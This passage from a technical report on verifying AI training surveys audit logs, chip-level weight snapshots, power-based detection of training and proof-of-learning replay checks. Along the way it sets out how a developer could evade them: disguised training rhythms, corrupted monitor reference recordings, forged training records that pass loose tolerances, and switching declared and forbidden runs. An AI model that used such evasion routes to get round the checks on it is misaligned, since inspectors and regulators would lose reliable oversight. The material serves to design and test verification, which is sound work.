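Software for scientific computing can already meet this standard. Seqera's *Audit logs* describes a version of its log that saves the full state of a record before and after each change, which the company says satisfies the US rules on electronic records. For 2 million log entries, these snapshots take between 3 and 40 gigabytes, less than one full checkpoint of Heron-7B. W&B's audit log shows that someone edited a run, but its published format has no field for the earlier value.

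The comparison does not hold where recording is voluntary. A chemist normally has to operate the chromatograph through the software that keeps the audit trail, but a researcher can train a model without starting a tracker. The tracker's audit trail therefore shows deleted entries but not runs that nobody logged. The scheduler is a better place for a compulsory trail, because on a well-run cluster nobody can use the chips without going through the scheduler.

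### Innocent gaps and concealment

Busy laboratories produce many mismatches even when no one is trying to hide anything. The inspector should ask for an explanation and then test it, preferably against records that the person who gave it could not have edited.

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The job crashed | An error message, a failed status in the scheduler, and a restart from the previous checkpoint | The job ended normally, or a later job loaded weights that it saved |
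| It was debugging | A few minutes' run on a little data, no saved weights, and a code fix soon afterwards | The job read a whole dataset and saved a finished model |
| Several people share the account | The whole team uses it routinely, and login records show who was connected | People use their own accounts for everything except one project |
| The tracker lost its connection | A complete local log, and other runs on the network with the same gap | Someone chose offline mode for this run and deleted the folder |
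| Routine clean-up removed the records | A written policy from before the run, applied to every project | The deletions affect one project or begin after notice of an inspection |

Selective deletion is especially informative. Suppose a team has 400 runs in MLflow, of which 40 crashed, and a researcher deletes 12, saying they were crashed runs. Until someone runs the permanent deletion command, the database still shows how each run ended. If all 12 finished normally, the explanation is false, and the inspector has good reason to recover the files and question the researcher. This does not prove a violation, because people also delete successful runs with uninteresting results.

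Jobs run from shared accounts are harder to trace because the account doesn't show who ran them. Door records, remote-login addresses and the author of the code commit can narrow down who it was. The inspector should also interview the account's users separately, before they can agree on an answer. A regulator can prevent much of the problem by requiring named accounts for any job that changes a model's weights.

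Many gaps will remain, particularly in a first audit, when many logs have expired under retention settings that nobody had considered. The inspector should record these gaps as unexplained and require better logging by the next visit. A finding of concealment needs stronger evidence, such as a checkpoint whose training job someone removed from the scheduler's records, or an explanation that two independent records contradict.

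## Checking chips and power use without relying on the developer's records

The laboratory's staff maintain the scheduler, the trackers and the repair tickets at the Leeds data centre. An administrator who wanted to hide the run that produced "tmp_eval_3" could alter all of them to agree. Comparing the records would then not expose the run, so the inspector also needs evidence that the developer cannot edit.

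Proposals to slow down AI development face the same problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and publish the totals. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) supports such disclosures and points out that a company could get round almost any limit by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. Dean and Larsen concede that logging alone is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For the developer with 10,000 chips, 6 percent of a month's supply is 432,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the remainder that could have trained Chinchilla.

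### Snapshots saved by the chips

Shavit's 2023 design would have chips keep their own log. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it after every gradient step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work, copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes the shard's hash. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could prepare for it.

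Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and the transcript of the run that created it. If the developer has no transcript, the inspectors have found an undeclared run, but they need a separate test to detect a forged transcript. The design also requires governments to track chips from the factory, so that a developer cannot train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

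One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run, which is why sampling works. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × (*T*<sub>m</sub> / *T*)

where

*q* = [*H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × (1 − e<sup>−*f* × *T*<sub>m</sub></sup>)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| *p* | Chance the inspector wants of catching the run |
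| *q* | Chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot |
| *H* | Size of run, in operations, above which the rule applies |
| *a* | Operations one chip can perform in a day |
| *T* | Length of the run in days |
| *T*<sub>m</sub> | Length of the monitoring period in days |
| *C* | Chips the developer owns |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots a chip saves per day |

The developer needs at least *H* / (*a* × *T*) chips to finish in time, and dividing this number by *C* gives the chance that a random chip took part. The last factor in *q* is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. If the inspector examines *s* chips, the chance that none of them reveals the run is (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>, and the formula gives the *s* that makes this equal to 1 − *p*. The factor *T*<sub>m</sub> / *T* reduces the number of chips to examine when a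 run lasts for several monitoring periods, because the inspector has several chances to catch it.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, and saves one snapshot every ten days on average. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips, the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

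1. The run needs 3.14 × 10²³ / 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3,634 chip-days, or 121 chips for 30 days.
2. A random chip therefore has a 0.121 percent chance of having taken part.
3. A chip that took part has a 1 − e<sup>−3</sup> = 95 percent chance of having saved a snapshot, so *q* ≈ 0.00115.
4. ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00115) ≈ 2,000 chips every 30 days, or about 24,300 a year.

At Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 24 inspectors for this one developer. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations is far easier to catch because it would occupy about 49,000 of the 100,000 chips. Shavit's table lists 60 inspections a year for a run of that size, while the formula gives four chips every 30 days, or about 49 a year.

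The result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a more realistic rate for sustained training, the GPT-3-sized run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 9,700 inspections a year would be enough. More frequent snapshots would hardly help with such runs, since a chip that spends the whole month on one already has a 95 percent chance of saving a snapshot. The 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least 2*H*, not to those just above the threshold, because snapshots from the first *H* operations don't prove that the developer continued past that point.

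Most short runs go undetected. For example, the 22-minute fine-tune of Heron-7B on eight chips would have about a 1 in 80 chance of leaving even one snapshot.

### How much of the design exists

More than three years later, the chip-level part is still mostly a proposal, and no chipmaker appears to sell AI chips with firmware that saves weight snapshots for inspectors. Some of the technology exists. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors. But the firmware would have to locate each program's weights in memory, and nobody had a simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

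Tracking chips has wider support. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres. Many data centres never train AI, and governments can secure the chip supply chain more easily because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Other researchers have tried to avoid depending on the chips at all. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes placing taps on network cables to copy the data passing between machines. Inspectors would then use isolated computers to examine a random sample of the recorded work. The developer would have to commit to its records beforehand, so it could not tailor them to the sample. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the same proposal, aims to make any evasion either very likely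 to be caught or too small to matter. That would not be enough for a sentience rule, which has to cover small runs too.

Power sensors are further along, and researchers have begun to test them.

### Detecting training from a data centre's power

When many chips train a model together, they draw a lot of power while they calculate gradients and less while they exchange the results. A large run repeats this cycle about once a second. Requests to a finished model arrive irregularly, so they don't produce such a steady cycle. An inspector could look for the cycle with a sealed meter on the data centre's power supply, without trusting any software inside.

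*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea in October on simulated power readings. In half the simulations, one large training run dominated the site, and in the rest the site was mostly answering users' requests. Small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in both. The detection software searched each five-minute recording for a rhythm that could speed up or slow down gradually, as it does in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link clogs.

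It detected at least 96 percent of the openly run training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it varied moderately. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

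A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window would give about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a single test of the whole day, which gave a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

They then tried eight ways for a developer to disguise training. The strongest hid it in 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped the test however long it continued. In trials with a small language model, this disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same loss, and another effective one required 267 percent more. Hiding a large run from the meter would therefore nearly double its share of the chip-hours,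 which an inspector might notice. For the Heron-7B fine-tune, 93 percent more computation would add less than three chip-hours, too little to deter a developer.

All the results come from a simulated data centre. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the other half themselves and could not check it against real readings, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The simulation also treats small training jobs as part of the normal background, so the software is meant to detect a run that dominates the site, and an undeclared fine-tune on eight chips would not stand out.

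### Measuring the current of a single chip

A sensor closer to the chip can detect much smaller jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The workloads were small, using a model with 168 million weights.

Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson instead taught it only what permitted work looked like (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and treated anything else as suspicious. The software examined current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious.

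On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside ordinary inference (running a finished model without changing its weights). Kimpson excluded four bursts that the recording cut short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. For 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the burst began, probably because of the previous burst, so these are weaker evidence of a quick response than the other 141.

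The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated text for only 28 minutes. No alarms occurred in that period, but it was too short to rule out several false alarms an hour during text generation. Even at one per 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would need a much lower rate or a quick second check.

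Two earlier studies that Kimpson summarises used labelled examples to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 percent accuracy from a chip's current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent using readings from the chips' own sensors. Their lowest detection rates, between 43 and 88 percent, were for disguised fine-tuning that changed only a small add-on to the model. A second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not test this kind of fine-tuning, though a sentience inspector would particularly want to detect it.

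The November monitor's accuracy depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that at once, but other faults gave no such sign. In one version, recordings of idle time helped to set the alarm threshold, but the software had not learned idling as a permitted pattern. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and gave no false alarms.

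A developer could also corrupt the reference recordings by training while the inspector is making them. Even a small amount of training in the recordings could make the monitor miss the best-hidden run without causing any extra alarms. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that no hidden training is taking place.

The inspector can protect the reference by supervising the recordings and spreading them over several days. A monitor that used a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. Before relying on the monitor, the inspector should also run training on the chip to check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor with the badly set threshold, which flagged only 0.17 percent of openly run training. But one of the corrupted monitors still recognised more than 99 percent of open training while missing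 hidden training, so the test runs should include training that resembles permitted work as closely as possible.

### What power readings leave out

Neither sensor shows which model someone trained, on what data or for what purpose. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes Heron-7B twice with the same settings and the same amount of text, once on customer-service transcripts and once on dialogues that teach it to report distress. The chips perform nearly the same calculations in both cases, so they draw nearly the same current.

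An alarm does not prove that training took place. The October method detects a regular rhythm, which some scientific programs and batches of inference also produce. The November method flags any undeclared work, and its alarm was on for 99.8 percent of the time that the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged training that produced no new model because the program discarded the updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which gives inspectors reason to investigate but does not establish a violation.

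| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Which weights a chip held; with a genuine transcript, how the developer trained them | Most very short runs | Design |
| Power meter for a whole site | That a large training-like job is running, and when | Small runs; the model, data and purpose | Simulation |
| Current probe on a chip | That the chip is doing undeclared work, and when | Whether the work is training; the model, data and purpose | Tests on single chips |
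| Network taps | Which model ran and what it computed, if inspectors can examine the recorded work | Work that never crosses a tapped cable; the purpose | Design |

A power sensor can give an inspector a specific time and place to investigate. For example, if a sensor in Leeds raises an alarm for one server from 02:10 to 02:32 and the scheduler lists no job there, the inspector can ask for the server's local logs and the storage records before they expire. The developer would then have to explain those 22 minutes of activity, which is harder than explaining a percentage of the month's chip-hours.

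The sensors are much less useful on machines used for legitimate training. Both late-2026 studies looked for training on chips that were supposed to be doing something else. If a law licensed some training, many clusters would be full of permitted runs, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would find those too. An undeclared run on such a cluster would look like any other training job.

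### The argument over verifying inference first

Researchers disagree about whether to begin by checking machines that are not supposed to be used for training. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI points out, so inspectors need a way to check a developer's claim that it uses them only for inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes this check from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits.

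Inference looks like an easier place to start than training, because the permitted work is narrow and an inspector can ask the declared model the same questions again and compare the answers. Under a complete pause on training, any training run would be a violation, so the inspector would not have to judge its purpose. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design, which hosted the chip in Kimpson's tests, gives inference-only use as its first example of a claim that developers should be able to prove. According to Lui, the AI 2040 plan proposes verifying inference first and training later. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the plan, describes it as an ambitious proposal for an international effort.

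Such tools could also make a pause less disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted uses. An earlier text, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, discussed whether chip owners could prove by cryptography alone that they were doing little besides a permitted computation. Its author doubted that the problem was worth solving, since the United States and China could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have a technician from each country set up each chip together.

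Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference verification, though without calling it useless. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now affects which agreements will be politically possible later, which is also a reason to start early on training verification.

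Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference. A developer could do this on chips reserved for inference and use the results to train elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests tighter controls, such as wiping the machines' memory every few minutes so that new checkpoints cannot be moved out in time. Its author guesses that any one of several such measures would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them, assuming AI does not speed up the search.

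A sentience law would probably need training verification, because it would permit most runs and forbid or license a few. Verifying inference would still narrow the search for undeclared runs. The developer with 10,000 chips used 1.7 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours that month to serve users. If the inspector confirmed that figure with sensors or repeated answers, they could set aside almost a quarter of the chip-hours and concentrate on the rest.

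AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for any of this technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The messages and code would be most valuable to a sentience inspector, because they could reveal what a run was for. But the inspectors would rely partly on the companies' existing monitoring systems, which a developer could falsify. Sealed meters would let them check the companies' figures.

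## Repeating sampled parts of a run

An inspector can replay part of a run to detect forbidden data inside a declared job, which neither power readings nor matching records can reveal. The inspector loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the declared steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the developer used other data, the two should differ. Shavit's plan for inspecting chips relies on a test of this kind to expose forged transcripts.

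### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for two commercial problems. A company may need to prove that it trained a model that someone else has stolen, and a customer who pays another firm to train a model may want to check that the firm did the work. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes that a regulator could use the same check.

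During training, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the learning rate and other settings. It then signs and timestamps the log. The inspector checks it in four steps:

1. Check the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the developer named. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
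2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints, and select the largest moves in each pass through the data. Genuine training mostly makes small moves, so Jia and colleagues expected a false record to contain conspicuous jumps.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment and repeat the *k* steps with the logged data and settings.
4. Measure the distance between the repeated weights and the logged ones, and reject the record if it exceeds a set tolerance.

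The checkpoint must contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the data and in its learning-rate schedule. Without these, the repeat can diverge from the original, and an honestly reported run can fail the test.

A raw distance between two sets of weights means little, since it depends on the size of the model. Jia and colleagues therefore divide it by a reference distance:

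normalised error = largest distance between a repeated and a logged checkpoint / *d*<sub>ref</sub>

Here *d*<sub>ref</sub> is the distance between two models trained by separate parties on the same data from different random starting weights. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error near 1 means the repeat is no closer to the original than an unrelated model is.

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image-recognition networks, each trained for 78,000 steps. For the smaller one, repeating single steps gave a normalised error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run in one go gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights, data order and settings. An inspector therefore has to start each segment from a saved checkpoint. The segments can be hundreds of steps long, because saving a checkpoint every 390 steps, or once per pass through the data, still kept the error well below 1.

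### Why identical runs drift apart

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

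*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may split one sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern that depends on the hardware, whereas an ordinary processor adds the numbers in sequence. With some settings, the order also depends on which part of the chip finishes first, so even the same machine can give different results for the same sum. Training then magnifies the difference, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

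Developers can remove much of this randomness by forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. According to *DASH* (2026), this is increasingly standard practice at companies, although it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. With that reduction, pretraining Heron-7B would take about 93,000 chip-hours instead of 58,000. *DASH* recovers part of the lost throughput with better scheduling. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

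A fixed order normally guarantees the same result only on the same type of chip. But *OPEN-1B* provides software that lets anyone repeat any step of one model's pretraining, bit for bit, on Nvidia graphics processors, ordinary processors or Apple computers. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

An inspector who can repeat a segment exactly can check it by comparing hashes, without allowing any tolerance. A regulator could require deterministic training for declarable runs, and for short fine-tuning runs the extra compute would be trivial. The requirement has to apply before the run starts, since nobody can make a finished run repeatable.

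### Choosing a tolerance

For all other runs, the inspector must decide how large an error to accept. This tolerance has to be higher than the errors in honest repeats and lower than the distance between unrelated models, but that leaves a wide range. The inspector will reject honest developers whose chips round differently if the tolerance is too tight, and will accept false records if it is too loose.

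Both mistakes occurred in the *SciCheck* experiments (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided each segment's error by the distance the weights moved when they repeated it, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in an honest run of their own. For one image network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on which honest run they used. The check still rejected about 3 percent of honest runs. It also accepted a segment in which training had stopped after 35 of the 50 declared steps, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance for that run was 0.65.

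An inspector can narrow the range by shortening the segments, which gives rounding errors less time to grow, and by measuring honest repeats on several types of chip. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each arithmetic operation in a network, so that a noisy operation doesn't loosen the check on the others. Whatever the method, the regulator should fix the tolerance and the longest permitted gap between checkpoints, because a developer could otherwise loosen the test by choosing a long gap.

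### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a run has 100 segments, 5 of them are false, and the inspector repeats 20 chosen at random. The first choice misses the false segments with a probability of 95/100, the second with 94/99, and so on:

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 76/81 ≈ 0.32

The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 68 percent. For a run with *N* segments, *F* of them false, and *n* repeated, the general formula is

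chance of detection = 1 − C(*N* − *F*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. It assumes that a false segment always fails when the inspector repeats it.

| False segments out of 100 | 10 repeated | 20 repeated | 40 repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | over 99% |

A 68 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a developer that weighs risks. In a simple calculation for a covert adversary, a penalty of about half the gain from a violation would make it unprofitable.

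In a long run, the number of checks an inspector needs depends much more on the share of segments that are false than on the total number of segments. If a share *s* is false, *n* random checks miss all the false segments with a probability of about (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the inspector needs 29 checks for a 95 percent chance of detection when a tenth of the run is false. If a twentieth is false, the inspector needs 59. Heron-7B's pretraining has 5,000 segments of about 12 chip-hours each, so 59 checks would use roughly 700 chip-hours, or 1.2 percent of the compute used in the original run.

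The same 59 checks have only a 1.2 percent chance of finding a single false segment among 5,000. This is a serious weakness under a sentience rule, because each segment covers about 400 million tokens, four times as much data as the fine-tune that taught Heron-7B to predict its own mistakes. A developer could hide a fine-tuning run's worth of forbidden data in one segment of pretraining. The best place would probably be near the end, where later training has little chance to overwrite what the model learned, so the inspector should always repeat the last few segments as well as the random ones.

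Short runs need no sampling. The declared fine-tune of Heron-7B used three chip-hours, so an inspector can repeat every segment in an afternoon.

The developer must not learn which segments the inspector will repeat until it has submitted hashes of every checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of their protocol that reveals the choices after each pass through the data, to save storage. In that version, once the last choice is public, a dishonest developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

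### Forged records that passed

Jia and colleagues argued that, for the kinds of forgery they had thought of, forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. A forger who has only the final weights would have to work out the earlier ones, and they showed that running gradient descent backwards takes at least as much computation as running it forwards.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that the earlier attack worked only under settings that an inspector could easily avoid. It then presented forgeries that worked under the original settings and took less computation than the earlier attack, and far less than honest training. All seven researchers who wrote the original paper helped to refute its security argument.

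Contrary to an earlier assumption, honest replay errors vary in size over a run, so a single fixed tolerance does not suit every step. When the logged change in weights between checkpoints is no larger than the tolerance, almost any replay result would pass. Forged records of this kind passed even when the inspector repeated every segment. A list of passes does not reveal this problem, so the inspector should print the size of each logged change beside its replay error.

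Fang and colleagues also showed that a developer who knows the inspector will repeat the largest moves in a run can influence which segments those are, so they are not a representative sample. In their tests, the inspector repeated the five largest moves in each pass through the data. These were all valid, but the rest of the record was false. An inspector can expose such a record by repeating a few other segments at random.

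Both faults have simple repairs. The inspector can choose at random, and can make the tolerance proportional to the movement. Fang and colleagues proposed accepting a segment only if

distance between the logged and repeated weights < *α* × the smaller of the two movements

where "movements" means the distances that the logged and repeated weights each travelled from the starting checkpoint. A small enough *α* also limits the angle between them, so a repeat that heads in a different direction fails. With *α* = 1, this rule rejected every forgery known at the time.

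The repaired test may still be insecure. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could formally prove any version of proof-of-learning robust without a better theory of how neural networks learn, partly because no one can say exactly how much honest repeats should vary. It is also unknown whether someone who has the final weights can find a different but fully valid path to them with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues tried several methods without success. They believed that no such method existed but could not rule one out.

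### Newer tests

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes what the inspector compares. The inspector never sees the training data. A program searches for artificial images that would move the weights along the logged path. If the record is genuine, those images should resemble the real data, which shaped the path. To measure the resemblance, the inspector trains new networks on the artificial images and tests them on real ones.

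Chang and colleagues tried this with three image networks and two datasets, comparing the honest record with seven forged ones each time. In all six combinations, the honest record's accuracy was between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery when there were enough artificial images. A forgery often scored higher when there were too few.

The method picks the best of several rival records. That suits a court deciding between an owner and a thief, but an inspector usually has one record from one developer, and the method has no threshold for accepting a record on its own. Chang and colleagues also did not test it on language models, where they expect the amount of computation to be a problem.

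*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also repeats a segment of the run, but compares gradients instead of weights. The inspector uses the same batch to compute the gradient at the repeated endpoint and at the logged one. The software then checks the whole distribution of differences, from the smallest to the largest, against limits measured in honest repeats on ten types of graphics processor. This is more likely to reveal a large change in a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide.

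They tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, along with an older language model, an image classifier and an image generator. They mostly trained and checked only a small section of each model, about 25 million weights for Qwen3-4B. In one experiment, the simulated developer cheated in 200 of 1,000 segments by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision or altering the input data. The test caught every false segment it examined and rejected no honest ones. In separate trials with stricter limits, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps.

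In a harder trial, the developer knew the limits and tried to change selected answers without exceeding them. When Su and colleagues used the single overall distance from proof-of-learning on Qwen3-4B, this attack never worked with one-step segments, but it changed 31 percent of the targeted answers with 400-step segments and all of them with 2,000-step segments. The attack failed at every segment length when they used the gradient test.

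They also showed why an inspector can't rely on testing the finished model. A developer changed all ten answers it targeted in an image classifier, yet overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent. A model trained to report distress in particular situations might look just as normal on a general benchmark.

The added computation depends on how much of the run the inspectors repeat. A committee of five that repeated 5 percent of a million-step run, in segments of 2,000 steps, added 14.3 percent to the computation. The developer had to store about 46 gigabytes of evidence, compared with 90 terabytes if it had saved every step. Su and colleagues warn that their limits may not hold after a large change in the model, software or hardware, and they do not cover attacks on the optimizer state.

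SciCheck, from November 2026, combines replay with a statistical screen. The developer posts a plan for the run, and the inspector trains a reference model under the same plan. Software compares the gradient statistics of the two runs, and the inspector repeats ten random segments of 50 steps each. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on 2,700 runs of three small networks. The full test rejected every run in which they had tampered with the gradients or corrupted the training labels. It also rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs.

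Runs with invented sections were harder to detect:

| Share of the run that was invented | Accepted in the tests | Predicted by (1 − *s*)<sup>10</sup> |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

Nearly all the misses happened because none of the ten segments chosen was an invented one. The statistical screen did not help because the forger had copied genuine statistics, which the software could hardly distinguish from those of an honest run. An inspector should therefore not accept a plausible loss curve or tidy tracker graphs as evidence that training took place.

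Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute time as training the model again, mostly because the reference model needs a full training run of its own. Fitting the statistical screen added to the total, while repeating the ten segments took less than a second and a half. For Heron-7B, a reference model would take another 58,000 chip-hours, too many for any inspectorate to use on every run. But replay alone did about as well as the full system in these tests, so an inspector could drop the reference model and set the tolerance from a few honest repeats. The error rates may not hold for Heron-7B, which has 14,000 times as many weights as the largest network tested (500,000).

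Xia and colleagues tested their prototype at a more realistic size, by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. It caught skipped updates and false reports of the loss. They also tested whether the developer's logs could guide the choice of segments, by checking steps with unusual losses or weight changes more often. On a smaller model, this cut audit time by 49 to 67 percent when the developer had secretly changed the learning rate. But when the developer had skipped updates, which rarely looked unusual, the audit took 38 percent longer than with random checks. Inspectors don't know in advance what kind of cheating to expect, so they should still choose most segments at random.

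### From ownership to compliance

Proof-of-learning was meant to establish who trained a model. An inspector usually knows that already, and needs to find out whether the record describes the model's original and only history.

In an ownership dispute, a thief forges a training record to avoid doing the training, so it is enough if forgery takes more compute than honest training. A developer hiding a violation has a different aim and may be willing to do both the hidden training and the work of producing a clean record. Suppose it fine-tunes Heron-7B once on dialogues that teach the model to report distress and once on customer-service transcripts. It declares the second run and uses the model from the first. The clean record takes three chip-hours to produce, and every segment passes because the declared training happened.

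To expose the switch, the inspector has to connect the record to the model in use. The hash of the deployed model should match that of the last declared checkpoint, and the end of each segment should match the start of the next. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol does not yet require these checks, so a developer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. If the developer keeps the forbidden model on a private server, the inspector must first find it by other means, such as storage records and lineage tests.

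Replay cannot reveal branches either. The inspector could reproduce all 5,000 segments of Heron-7B's pretraining exactly and learn nothing about a run that started from a copied checkpoint. SciCheck deliberately leaves out whatever a scientist tried before posting a plan. That is sensible for checking a published result, but a sentience inspector would want to see those early experiments.

The start of the record is easier to check. If a developer claims to have begun with random weights, the statistical test of Jia and colleagues can reveal earlier training. It flagged one of their networks after an average of seven steps and the other after a single step. A fine-tune begins with weights that someone has already trained, so the inspector also has to check the record of the parent model and of each model before it, back to a random start. Xia and colleagues similarly point out that a valid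 hash does not certify anything that happened before the checkpoint.

Fang and colleagues note that different data can sometimes produce the same update, so a successful replay does not prove that the developer used the batch in the log. Memorisation tests and rules for choosing random seeds can supplement data hashes lodged before training.

Even if the data is genuine, replay shows only that the developer used it, not whether the rules allowed it. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data from their threat model if the developer committed to it openly. If a file listed as customer-service transcripts contains dialogues about distress, the run will replay without error, and the inspector will discover the violation only by reading the file.

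## Testing which data a model was trained on

A developer's data files are informative only if the model was trained on those files and nothing else. A developer could leave a batch of dialogues about distress out of the log, or list harmless text in its place. Two papers from 2023 formalized this problem, and much of the later work builds on them.

### What the record has to prove

Shavit named the general problem "proof of training transcript". A solution would consist of rules for how the developer trains the model and reports the training, and a test for the inspector. The test must accept a true transcript with high probability. It must also reject one whose data or settings differ substantially from the truth, unless the forger uses more than some amount of computation *F*. A good solution makes *F* very large and keeps the inspector's work small.

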